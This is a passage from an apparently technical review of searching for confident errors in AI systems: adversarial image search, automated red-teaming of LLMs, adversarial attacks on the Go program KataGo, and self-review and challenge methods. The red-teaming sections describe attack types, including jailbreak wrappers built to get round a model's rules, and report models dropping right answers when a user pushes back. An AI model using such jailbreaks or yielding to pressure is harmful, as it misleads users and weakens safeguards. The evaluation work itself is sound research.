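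The ratio of actual to expected errors is noisy in small searches. A calibrated system that gives 20 answers at 90% confidence will make 2 errors on average, but it will make 4 or more about 13% of the time. It would almost never make 20 errors when 5 were expected.

Bennette and colleagues used the ratio to test a new way of choosing images for an expert to label. They looked for images where a smaller change than usual was enough to flip the classifier's answer:

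1. For each image *x*, start with a heavily altered copy that the classifier labels differently. Move the copy back towards the original in small random steps, keeping only steps that preserve the different label. The result is a nearby image *x′* with a different label.
2. Measure the average difference per pixel between *x* and *x′*.
3. Fit a curve, *F*, that gives the typical difference at each confidence level.
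4. Subtract the typical difference from the measured one:

$$d(x) = \text{difference}(x, x') - F(c(x))$$

5. Ask the expert to label the images with the lowest *d*, whose labels are more fragile than their confidence suggests.

Only the last step needs a person, although the first requires a great many queries to the classifier. The researchers tested the method on three classifiers with deliberate weaknesses, such as a cat-and-dog classifier whose training data contained no black cats. They ran each search 1,000 times, with 50 labels per search. On the cat-and-dog classifier, the average ratio was about 4 after 20 labels and still above 2 after 50. Random sampling and the earlier methods, including that of Lakkaraju and colleagues, had ratios close to 1. The first six errors were images of dogs with light fur or on light backgrounds that the classifier had labelled as cats. An expert could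 have worked out the cause from these images.

The comparison favours the new method somewhat, since the older methods were not designed to maximise this ratio. Choosing the least confident images above the threshold found more errors in total than the new method did. But the new method found more errors than random sampling at similar levels of confidence, as a search for confident errors should.

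A system that is well calibrated overall can still be overconfident on one slice of inputs, so a high ratio does not prove that the system is overconfident in general. The cat-and-dog classifier's confidence matched its accuracy fairly well overall, but the search found a slice where it did not. To confirm overconfidence on a slice, a tester should describe the slice, collect new inputs that fit the description, and calculate the ratio again on those inputs.

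The original method worked only on images. *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* (Bennette, Dufek and colleagues, 2021) extended it by training a substitute network to imitate the classifier and show the direction in which to change an input. The average ratio was close to 1 for a text classifier with little overconfidence, about 2 for a classifier of speech sounds, and higher for a very overconfident classifier of yeast proteins. The search is more trustworthy because it found few surprises when there were few to find. But the method needs numerical features that it can change by small amounts. Sentences have no obvious equivalent, so searches on language models usually have another model rewrite the text.

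### Automated search on language models

Khandelwal (2026), in *AdversaBench*, built a small search of this kind. It starts from 45 handwritten prompts that test reasoning, following instructions, and using tools. An attacking model changes each prompt in one of five ways:

| Change | What the attacking model does |
|---|---|
| Rephrase | Restates the task in other words |
| Inject a distractor | Adds a plausible but misleading condition |
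| Flip the role | Presents the task through a hostile persona |
| Add constraints | Appends requirements that conflict with the task |
| Jailbreak wrapper | Places the task in a template designed to get round a model's rules |

Four times out of five, the program reuses the change that has worked best so far on that type of task; otherwise it picks one at random. This is a simpler solution to the bandit problem. The target model answers the changed prompt, and three other models judge whether the response is a failure. If they disagree, a fourth decides. The search makes up to five attempts per prompt.

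The target, Llama 3.1 8B, eventually failed on all 45 prompts. Khandelwal deliberately chose a weak model, so we can't infer much about current systems from this result, but the number of attempts needed is informative. Instruction-following tasks took 2.4 attempts on average, compared with 1.1 for reasoning and tool use. The search did not record the target's confidence, so the failures it found are not necessarily confident errors. A tester could measure confidence by asking the target for a confidence figure with each response.

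The study reports how often the three judges disagreed, but not how often they were wrong, because nobody compared their verdicts with human ones. The judges were unanimous on every reasoning prompt but split on 2 tool-use prompts and 5 instruction prompts. Khandelwal gives the last figure as 33% of 15 prompts, but the published agreement rates fit a total of 30 prompts, the size of an earlier pilot, not 45. If the verdicts came from the pilot, the judges split on half of the instruction prompts.

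Agreement among the judges would not prove them right. Nearly every verdict was "failure", so a judge that always gave that verdict would have agreed with the others most of the time. Each prompt also had a fixed description of correct behaviour, but changing a prompt by adding a condition that conflicts with the task can change what a good response looks like. One of the original prompts already contains a conflict, because it asks for a summary in exactly three sentences and also for a detailed explanation. Two judges failed a long answer to it and one passed it, which is a reasonable disagreement given the conflicting instructions. To measure a judge's error rate, testers should give it responses that people have already marked, including plenty of good ones.

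In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a judge that combined keyword rules, similarity to known failures and behavioural signals. They report that it was right 89% of the time. Their search found 47 failures with a budget of 1,000 prompts. If the judge were equally accurate on good and bad responses, it would catch about 42 of 47 real failures but also flag about 105 of the other 953 responses. Because failures are rare, most flagged responses would be false alarms, so human confirmation, which the researchers included, is essential.

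The search was for security failures in the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, such as disclosing private information or misusing tools. Like AdversaBench, it did not measure the target's confidence. Its main contribution is a way to keep a search from finding the same failure repeatedly. Within the fixed budget, the set of prompts had to meet a minimum diversity and produce failures in most of six categories. With the same budget, human experts found 12 failures and an earlier automated method found 23.

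| Search | Failures found | Not previously known | Categories with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, up to 1,000 prompts | 47 | 12 | 6 of 6 |
| No diversity requirement | 39 | 6 | 4 of 6 |
| No category requirement | 44 | 10 | 2 of 6 |
| No limit on prompts | 52 | 13 | 6 of 6 |

The third row shows that the number of failures found is a poor measure of a search. Without the category requirement, the system found almost as many failures, but none in four of the categories. Removing the limit on prompts added only five failures and lowered the yield from 4.7 to 1.1 failures per 100 prompts.

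The paper reports two conflicting results for the system without the step that repeatedly alters successful prompts. One is 35 failures with a judge accuracy of 88%, and the other is 42 failures with a judge accuracy of 76%. The general finding about diversity is plausible, but the exact numbers may not be reliable.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

The most thorough search for confident errors took place in the board game Go, where the rules determine the winner without a judge. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it.

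KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the probability of winning, which serves as a confidence figure for every position. The program searches ahead before each move, and its strength depends on how many positions it examines, known as visits. With 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

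Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go-playing AI. The attacker played repeatedly against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it improved. It learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights.

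The first successful attack was against KataGo playing without search. The attacker got KataGo to pass while it was behind under the scoring rules it had trained on, and the game ends when both players pass. KataGo lost 247 of 250 games this way, a win rate of 1.2%. After its last move, it always put its chance of winning above 99.5%, an overconfidence gap of more than 98 percentage points. On average, it predicted a win by about 135 points when it was one move away from losing by 86.

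The attacker's network predicted that the attacker would win 98.6% of these games, and it won 98.8%. A neural network can therefore evaluate such positions accurately if it has trained on them. Wang and colleagues suggest that KataGo evaluated them incorrectly because they were very different from the games it had played against itself, which would make them novel inputs.

This attack exploited a technicality, and a simple rule against early passing stopped it completely. The researchers then trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it found a more serious weakness. It steered games towards cyclic groups, which are connected groups of stones that form a closed ring:

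1. The attacker places a small group of stones that looks lost.
2. KataGo surrounds it, and its own stones join up into a ring.
3. The attacker slowly surrounds the ring from outside while KataGo plays elsewhere.
4. The attacker captures the whole ring, and the loss is usually too large for KataGo to recover.

The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo playing at 4,096 visits per move, after training with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. But amateurs beat the attacker easily, and it ranked as a beginner on a public server.

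For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture, when it was too late to save the ring. In one game the researchers analysed, a person who had played for only a few months might have found the saving move.

Letting KataGo search more before each move made the attack less successful but did not stop it. The attacker won 82% of 50 games against KataGo with a million visits per move and 72% of 50 games with 10 million, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware. The researchers also took ten positions where KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of them. But in five positions from games it had lost with a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

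### What happens inside the network

To see how KataGo misjudges rings, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of nearly identical positions. They broke the ring by moving one or two stones or changing their colour, without changing the best move or the likely winner. KataGo's evaluation still changed dramatically.

Each layer of the network has 256 channels, which are maps of the board that respond to different patterns. At layer 26, two or three channels differed across the entire board between the ring and the broken ring. Earlier layers showed no comparable difference. The channels did not change when the researchers altered a position whose ring was already broken. The same channels also changed most in a later version of KataGo that had trained on positions with rings.

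This links particular channels to the error but does not fully explain it. Differences between the old and the retrained network began to grow several layers before layer 26, so the channels there may only pass on a mistake that starts elsewhere. KataGo's developer, David Wu, has suggested that the network evaluates whether a group is safe with a local method that fails on rings, which rarely occur in normal games.

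### People can repeat the attack

A strong Go player on the research team studied the attacker's games and learned the strategy. Without help from a computer, this player won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a public Go server. The player also beat it after giving it nine free stones at the start, a handicap that would make a human professional almost certain to win. Other people have since used ring attacks against several top programs.

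The attacking program itself did much less well against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Even those wins are notable for a beginner-level player, since the best human players almost never beat these programs. The human player understood the idea behind the attack and could adapt it to a new opponent, while the attacking program's predictions were still tuned to KataGo. This difference supports describing patterns in words, as in step 6 of the loop.

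### Defences and new attacks

From December 2022, KataGo's developer set 0.08% of its training games to begin from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original attacker could not win any of 400 games against KataGo with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new version, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. It still used rings, but in a different part of the board.

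Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more systematically. The first was KataGo's own defence of training on known attacks, tested after much more of that training. The second alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The third was a new program built on a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly, whereas KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods. Newly trained attackers beat all three defences. Some of the results in the table come from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI.

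| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | Ring, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of training | Ring, separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
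| After nine rounds of training | Ring, separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The attacks' win rates were mostly lower than the original 97.3%, and one attack almost stopped working when the program searched more. Defending against any single known attack also took few resources. But the protection did not extend to small variations. A program that had learned to resist one kind of ring often lost to another, even though people see little difference between the rings and find them all about equally easy to handle. A human expert could also repeat several of the new attacks.

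The vision transformer result makes it unlikely that the convolutional network is the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training is responsible, because a program trained only against copies of itself may never encounter the situations it misjudges. The attack that gives KataGo two stones shows that rings are not its only weakness.

During the nine rounds of training, three of the intermediate versions seemed fairly resistant because the attackers trained against them won few games. The final attacker, which had trained for longer, beat all three. The earlier attackers had probably got stuck on poor strategies. A search that finds few errors is therefore weak evidence of resistance if little effort went into it, and a report should state how many queries or how much computing power the search used.

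The computing power needed to find attacks limits this approach as a defence. In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them. Searches that need less would allow more rounds and more varied attacks. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one candidate, MADRID, which doesn't train an attacker and instead looks for a varied set of situations that defeat a program.

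Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and few users of other systems face an opponent who has practised against a copy of the system. The published attacks cover networks only up to May 2024. Volunteers have continued to train KataGo, and a new strongest network came out in April 2026. The older win rates do not apply to it, but its greater strength is no evidence that it can resist such attacks, because the networks that lost were already far stronger than any person.

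## Making a system attack its own answers

Searching for new inputs shows which kinds of question a system gets wrong. To decide whether to trust a particular answer, a user can challenge it and see whether the system changes the answer or becomes less confident in it. The most thorough method is adversarial review, in which a model is asked to find faults in an answer, given by itself or another copy of the model, before judging whether the answer is right.

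These attacks don't need an answer key while the system is in use, so they suit novel inputs, whose right answers may still be unknown. But they help only if they affect wrong answers more than right ones, and testers have to check that on questions with known answers.

| Attack, cheapest first | Extra work per answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge the answer | One short message | The answer changes |
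| Present the answer as someone else's | One query in a new conversation | Confidence falls |
| Add distractions | One query for each rival answer | The answer or the confidence changes |
| Order a fault-finding review | A full run by a fresh copy or another model | The reviewer finds a fault or reports low confidence |

### Challenging the answer

The easiest attack is a follow-up message that expresses doubt. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. They replied to each answer with "Are you sure?" and, in a separate copy of the conversation, with "You are wrong!", giving no hint in either case.

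| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": right answers abandoned | Wrong answers fixed | "You are wrong!": right answers abandoned | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 30 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 93 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

A model that rechecked its work when challenged would fix many wrong answers and abandon few right ones. After "Are you sure?", Gemini 3 Pro abandoned almost none of its right answers, but it fixed only 7 of its 31 wrong ones (23%). GPT-5.2 abandoned 72 of its 133 right answers (54%) and fixed 6 of its 67 wrong ones (9%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely changed its answers after the same question, but "You are wrong!" made it abandon 93 of its 131 right answers (71%).

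For those last two models, a changed answer mostly reflects how the challenge was worded. GPT-5.2 changed its answers more when the challenge expressed doubt, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answers more when the challenge contradicted them, so a result for one wording does not carry over to another. The counts also leave out cases where a model replaced one wrong answer with another. Those changes would be useful warnings, so the table may understate how many errors a challenge can expose.

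Saadat and Nemzer also asked for a confidence figure from 1 to 100. Their score adds the figure for each right answer and subtracts it for each wrong one. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, with 13,795, which they interpret as good calibration. But a model with the same 169 right and 31 wrong answers that always reported 100 would score 100 × (169 − 31) = 13,800, so the score can't show whether Gemini's confidence was informative. The confidence figures from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 must have carried some information about which answers were doubtful, because their scores are only possible if their mean confidence in wrong answers was at most 71 and 76, respectively. Even so, both models gave up right answers under pressure.

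Ideally, a system would keep the changes that fix errors and block the ones that introduce them. This is hard because, as *One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) explains, a change does harm exactly when the first answer was right. Blocking harmful changes therefore requires determining whether the first answer was right, and a system that could do that would not need the challenge.

In one of Hu's examples, a small model correctly answered that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice. It switched to the opposite answer after receiving the answers of three other models that had chosen it. To block that switch, a filter would need to identify the original explanation as correct.

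Hu measured how well signals such as stated confidence, token probabilities and internal activity separated right first answers from wrong ones. The best AUROC for each combination of model and question set ranged from 0.64 to 0.89. A classifier trained on the models' written reasons for changing their answers did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.46. These were open-weight models with at most 72 billion parameters, so the figures may be higher for frontier models, but the argument applies to any model. By the same argument, challenges that bring new information, such as a retrieved document or a test result, should work better.

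### Presenting the answer as someone else's

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense measured how much more confident models are in their own answers than in answers from a user. They gave six open-weight models multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, placed each of the four options either in the model's turn or in the user's message, and asked how likely that option was to be right.

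Average confidence was higher when the same answer appeared in the model's own turn. The difference was 15.8 points when the researchers read the probability of the word "true", 18.1 points when they asked for a percentage, and 26.8 points when the model chose from a scale of "very low" to "very high". (The paper's abstract gives the largest difference as 26%.) The difference ranged from 1.5 to 46 points across individual models. For GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the study, it was 8 to 22 points.

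Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The total averaged 198% to 315% when the answer was in the model's turn and 135% to 243% when it was in the user's message, depending on how the researchers asked. They suggest copying the answer into a user's message before asking for the confidence figure, which reduces overconfidence but doesn't remove it.

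The improvement might not help anyone find the errors, though. Three of every four answers in the main test were wrong, so anything that lowered all the confidence figures would have improved calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured ECE, the Brier score and mean confidence, none of which isolates how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and they saw no clear overall separation. One group of wrong answers is more promising, because the models gave them almost no confidence when they came from the user but up to 60% when they appeared in the model's own turn.

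The same bias affects whether models correct an error. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put an error such as "1 + 1 = 3" either in a user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and let the model continue. The blind spot is the share of recoveries that disappear when the error is in the model's own reply:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after an error in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy after the same error in a user's message}}$$

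A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate falls when an error is in its own reply rather than in a user's message. For example, a model that recovers from 60% of errors in a user's message but only 21% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% for 14 open-weight models without step-by-step reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%.

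Tsui attributes the blind spot to post-training on example conversations that rarely show a model correcting itself. Two results support this. Training one small model on 5,306 examples that included corrections cut its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models, whose training data are full of phrases such as "wait" and "hold on", had a small or negative blind spot. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89.3%.

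However, the 64.5% figure describes planted errors that the models could often recognise. Tsui also took errors that models had made themselves and presented them as a user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these. Presenting an error as someone else's removes a bias but does not supply missing knowledge, so I expect the same or worse results on novel inputs, where missing knowledge is a more common cause of error.

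### Adding distractions

A firmer test is to argue for each rival answer and see whether the model keeps its original one. *CaliDist* (Jawad and Caragea, 2026) automates this for questions with a fixed set of options. For each option the model did not choose, it writes a distraction in one of three styles. An assertion cites an authority ("Wikipedia claims the answer is ..."), a probe suggests the option ("Do you think the answer could be ...?"), and a corrupted sample inserts a false cue into the question.

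Suppose the model first gave answer $\hat{y}$ with confidence *p*, and that after distraction *j* it gives answer $\hat{y}_j$ with confidence $p_j$. With *k* distractions, the method calculates how often the answer changed, weighted by confidence, and how far average confidence moved:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j:\ \hat{y}_j \neq \hat{y}} p_j, \qquad \delta = \left|\,p - \frac{1}{k}\sum_j p_j\right|$$

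The reliability score is $(1-\mu)/\delta$, with a tiny constant added to δ to avoid division by zero. The method then multiplies the original confidence by a factor between 0 and 1, which rises with the score along a curve fitted to 200 checked answers.

Suppose a model gives an answer with 95% confidence. After one distraction it switches to another answer with 80% confidence, and after a second it keeps its answer with 70% confidence. Then μ is 0.40, δ is 0.20 and the score is 3. If it had kept its answer both times with 93% confidence, the score would be 50, and the method would reduce its confidence less.

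Average ECE across seven sets of questions fell from 23% to 7%, but much of that improvement probably comes from the 200 checked answers rather than the distractions. When Llama 3.1 8B had to recognise paraphrases, two ordinary recalibration methods using the same checked answers cut ECE from 13.5% to 3.7% and 4.3%. Jawad and Caragea report an ECE of 2.5% for CaliDist in that comparison, but 7.0% in their main results for the same model, task and distraction style.

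AUROC is better evidence because recalibration with a single rising curve cannot improve it. For Qwen3 8B, CaliDist raised AUROC on all four tasks with published figures, from a range of 0.54–0.70 to 0.64–0.78, so the distractions did expose some of the model's errors. The method also needed only a moderate number of extra queries, two for a question with three options and nine for one with ten.

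The method worked much less well when commercial models stated their confidence in words. GPT-4o mini's ECE was 11.9% without distractions and 10.9% to 12.2% with them, depending on the style. Gemini 2.0 Flash's was 12.7% without them and 12.3% to 13.0% with them. All the models in the study were small or fast, and the distractions might not affect a larger model. A model may also repeat its consistent errors despite the distractions.

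### Ordering a fault-finding review

The attacks so far let the model decide how to respond. A review can instead give the model a specific task, and the choice of task matters. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models debated policy questions in pairs and privately stated their chance of winning after each round. Only one side can win, so the average should be 50%. It started at 72.9% and rose to 83.3% after both sides had read each other's arguments. In 61.7% of debates, both sides finished with at least 75% confidence. This suggests that asking a model to defend its position will not make it more cautious, although confidence in winning a debate is not the same as confidence in being right.

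In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour and colleagues asked reviewers to attack the answers instead. They had three models attempt 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of realistic changes to large software projects that average 107 lines across four files. A fresh copy of each model then reviewed the proposed code change (a patch) and estimated the probability that it was correct. The reviewer could read the project but not run code.

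The ordinary reviewer judged whether the patch was correct. The fault-finding reviewer had the same information but was instructed to look for overlooked cases, gaps and ways the patch could fail before giving an estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted success, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted success, fault-finding review | 61% | 62% | 47% |
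| ECE, ordinary review | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| ECE, fault-finding review | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| AUROC, ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, fault-finding review | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Fault-finding lowered ECE for all three models. It also lowered the share of failed patches that reviewers rated at 70% or more, from 72% to 45%. The average cost rose from $0.23 to $0.52 per task because the reviewers took almost twice as many steps.

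For example, one patch for Open Library, an online book catalogue, added a new identifier to the list of fields that the program fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave this plausible one-line change an 85% chance of success. The fault-finding reviewer followed the data further, noticed that a later function would leave the identifier out of the output, and gave the patch a 25% chance. The patch failed. In another case, though, the fault-finding reviewer found only "minor concerns" and lowered the estimate from 92% to 85% for a patch that also failed.

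Even after fault-finding, all three models were overconfident by at least 20 points. They were also not much better at telling good patches from bad ones than they had been before any patch existed, when they made estimates from only the task and the original code. AUROC for those earlier estimates was 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts a reviewer from how hard the task is, although the differences between methods are not statistically significant.

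### A uniform drop or a real signal

A lower ECE does not prove that a review found anything. These models were overconfident, so a reviewer that simply became more pessimistic about every patch would also have improved their calibration. To separate the two effects, Kaddour and colleagues compared how much confidence fell on failed and successful patches. If $c_i$ is the confidence in patch *i* before the attack and $c'_i$ the confidence after it, then

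$$\text{signal} = \underset{\text{wrong}}{\text{mean}}\,(c_i - c'_i)\; -\; \underset{\text{right}}{\text{mean}}\,(c_i - c'_i)$$

The signal is zero when the attack lowered confidence equally for all answers, and positive when it lowered confidence more for wrong answers.

| | Drop on failed patches | Drop on successful patches | Signal | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 12 points | 11 points | 1 point | 0.70 |
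| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 points | 5 points | 13 points | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16 points | 8 points | 8 points | 0.09 |

The drop was uniform for GPT-5.2-Codex, so subtracting about 12 points from every figure would have given the same result without the review. Platt scaling, a recalibration method that fits an S-shaped curve to checked answers, did much better, with an ECE of 0.01 compared with 0.30 for fault-finding.

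For Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, the attack seems to have found real faults, but neither result is statistically significant. With only 22 successes for Gemini and 27 for Claude, the study could easily have missed a real effect. If the true differences are as large as the measured ones, I estimate a study would need about 440 tasks for Gemini and 270 for Claude to have an 80% chance of a significant result.

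An ECE of 0.01 is also less impressive than it looks, because reporting 35% for every patch would give an ECE of zero. The Brier score is a fairer comparison. Reporting each model's own success rate for every patch would give Brier scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20, while fault-finding review did worse for all three, at 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26. But a constant works only when the success rate is known, and a rate from familiar tasks would be wrong for novel ones. An attack that lowers confidence more on wrong answers than on right ones could still help there, so testers should report the two drops separately for any attack they use.

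The same test applies to the attacks that take less compute. CaliDist's higher AUROC suggests that it helps separate right answers from wrong ones, at least for one small model. GPT-5.2's response to "Are you sure?" is misleading, because the model abandoned a larger share of its right answers than it fixed of its wrong ones.

### Fresh copies and other models

The reasoning that led a model to an answer might influence its review of that answer, and starting a new conversation removes that reasoning. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 30 pieces of code and text with 150 planted errors. The study scored reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 27.1% when it reviewed the work in the same conversation and 28.6% in a new one, but the difference was not significant.

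Adding a different model helped more. Two reviews by fresh copies found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one review by a fresh copy and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not find significantly fewer errors than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was no better than a fresh copy.

A different model is not always a stricter reviewer, either. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro review 25 patches by each model, and both were more confident that GPT's patches were correct. GPT's average confidence was 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini's was 91% for GPT's patches and 72% for its own. The paper describes GPT's scores as a preference for its own work, but a simpler explanation is that GPT's patches were better, as its higher success rate suggests. Having Gemini review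 GPT's patches in place of GPT would have made the overconfidence worse.

The value of a second model depends on whether it makes the same errors as the first, and the evidence on that conflicts. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 checked agents' work against lists of requirements. On average, their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all of a decision model's confident errors, even with high reasoning effort. The tasks differ, and some of the shared errors may reflect disagreements between the human raters. Still, two models can disagree on many doubtful cases and make the same mistake when both are confident, which is when a second opinion matters most.

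Adding reviewers does not necessarily solve this. When Hu let groups of models revise their answers after seeing each other's, groups that started mostly wrong usually settled on a wrong answer. Increasing the group size from 6 to 24 made no difference. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that more than 80 agents, including some instructed to refute the claim, agreed that there was a security flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

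A reviewer may also fail because it barely examines the answer. Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?*, had two models answer questions about a supplied passage and then judge their own answers. While judging, they gave the passage three to five times less attention than while answering, and they barely attended to the answer under review. (Attention here means the weights that control how much each part of the input feeds into the model's calculations. Low weights suggest that the model neglected the text but do not prove it.)

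On three of the four sets of questions, the models were less accurate at judging their answers than at producing them. Approving every answer without review would have been more accurate on those three sets, because an approval is correct whenever the answer is.

Reviewers also need something to check an answer against. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge missed a fault in an answer until it also received the three source passages. Telling a reviewer to quote the relevant source, run the program or redo the calculation should therefore help more than telling it to be critical, because these steps give it information that the original answer lacked.

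### What it means when a reviewer finds nothing

Even a useful reviewer gives less protection when a system makes more errors. In a hypothetical example, a reviewer flags 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. The system gets 100 of every 1,000 answers wrong on familiar inputs and 400 of every 1,000 wrong on novel ones.

| | Familiar inputs, 10% wrong | Novel inputs, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|
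| Wrong answers flagged | 60 | 240 |
| Right answers flagged | 180 | 120 |
| Wrong answers not flagged | 40 | 160 |
| Right answers not flagged | 720 | 480 |
| Share of unflagged answers that are wrong | 5% | 25% |

Someone who accepts only unflagged answers will be wrong about once in 19 times on familiar inputs and one time in four on novel ones, even if the reviewer does equally well on both.

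If the error rate is *e*, the reviewer flags a share *d* of wrong answers and a share *f* of right ones, then the odds that an unflagged answer is wrong are

$$\frac{e}{1-e} \times \frac{1-d}{1-f}$$

The second fraction describes the reviewer. Here it is 0.4/0.8, so when the review doesn't flag an answer, the odds of error halve, whatever they were before. They fall from 1 to 9 to 1 to 18 on familiar inputs, and from 2 to 3 to 1 to 3 on novel ones. Interpreting an unflagged answer therefore requires a rough estimate of the error rate before the review.

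Real reviewers can be weaker than this. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches for Django, a tool for building websites. All the patches had passed a benchmark's tests, but stricter checks classed 55 of them as wrong. Across all models and effort settings, the reviewers rejected wrong patches in 205 of 495 reviews (41%) and correct ones in 27 of 315 (9%), so wrong patches passed review 0.64 times as often as correct ones. About one in six Django patches that pass the benchmark's tests is wrong by the stricter checks. Starting from that share, review would lower the proportion of wrong patches among those accepted from 16.7% to about 11%.

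Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and still accepted 45% at high effort. Some of the patches it accepted may have been good enough, because the task description may not have required what the stricter test checked for 32 of the 55 wrong patches.

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) found a much higher detection rate for a coding agent, which rejected all 157 faulty programs from HumanEval, a well-known set of short exercises, but also 26 of 143 correct ones (18%). The agent ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, but in 168 of those it replaced the program with its own version and ran only that, so its tests gave little evidence about the program under review. The exercises were shorter than the Django patches, and nobody had selected the faulty programs for passing a test. Still, the contrast shows how much a reviewer's detection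 rate depends on what it reviews.

The invented example assumed the same detection rate on familiar and novel inputs, which is probably too optimistic. A reviewer that shares the system's training is likely to lack the same facts and apply the same wrong method, so it will approve more of the errors caused by novelty. If the detection rate falls from 60% to 40% on novel inputs, a third of unflagged answers are wrong. If it falls to 20%, the reviewer flags right and wrong answers equally often, and 40% of unflagged answers are wrong, the same as without a review. But familiarity can also weaken a review. In an exploratory analysis by Shen and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 tended to accept wrong patches when it remembered the official solution from its training.

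Testers can use a design from *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, to measure blind spots that affect both a model's answers and its checks. Several models answer the same questions, then judge every answer without knowing which model wrote it. The comparison uses only wrong answers and adjusts for how lenient each judge is and how convincing each model's errors are. If a model still approves its own errors more often than other models' errors, it has such a blind spot or favours its own style. Running the test separately on familiar problems and novel variants would give the share of wrong answers caught in each set, and the judgements of right answers would give the share wrongly rejected.

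## Estimating a failure rate from the failures found

A search can show that a system fails in a certain way, but not how often it does so. The number of failures found depends on the search as well as the system. With the same target and budget, Wei and colleagues' search found about four times as many failures as human experts did. Khandelwal's search eventually succeeded on every starting prompt, but the system it targeted does not fail on every question users ask.

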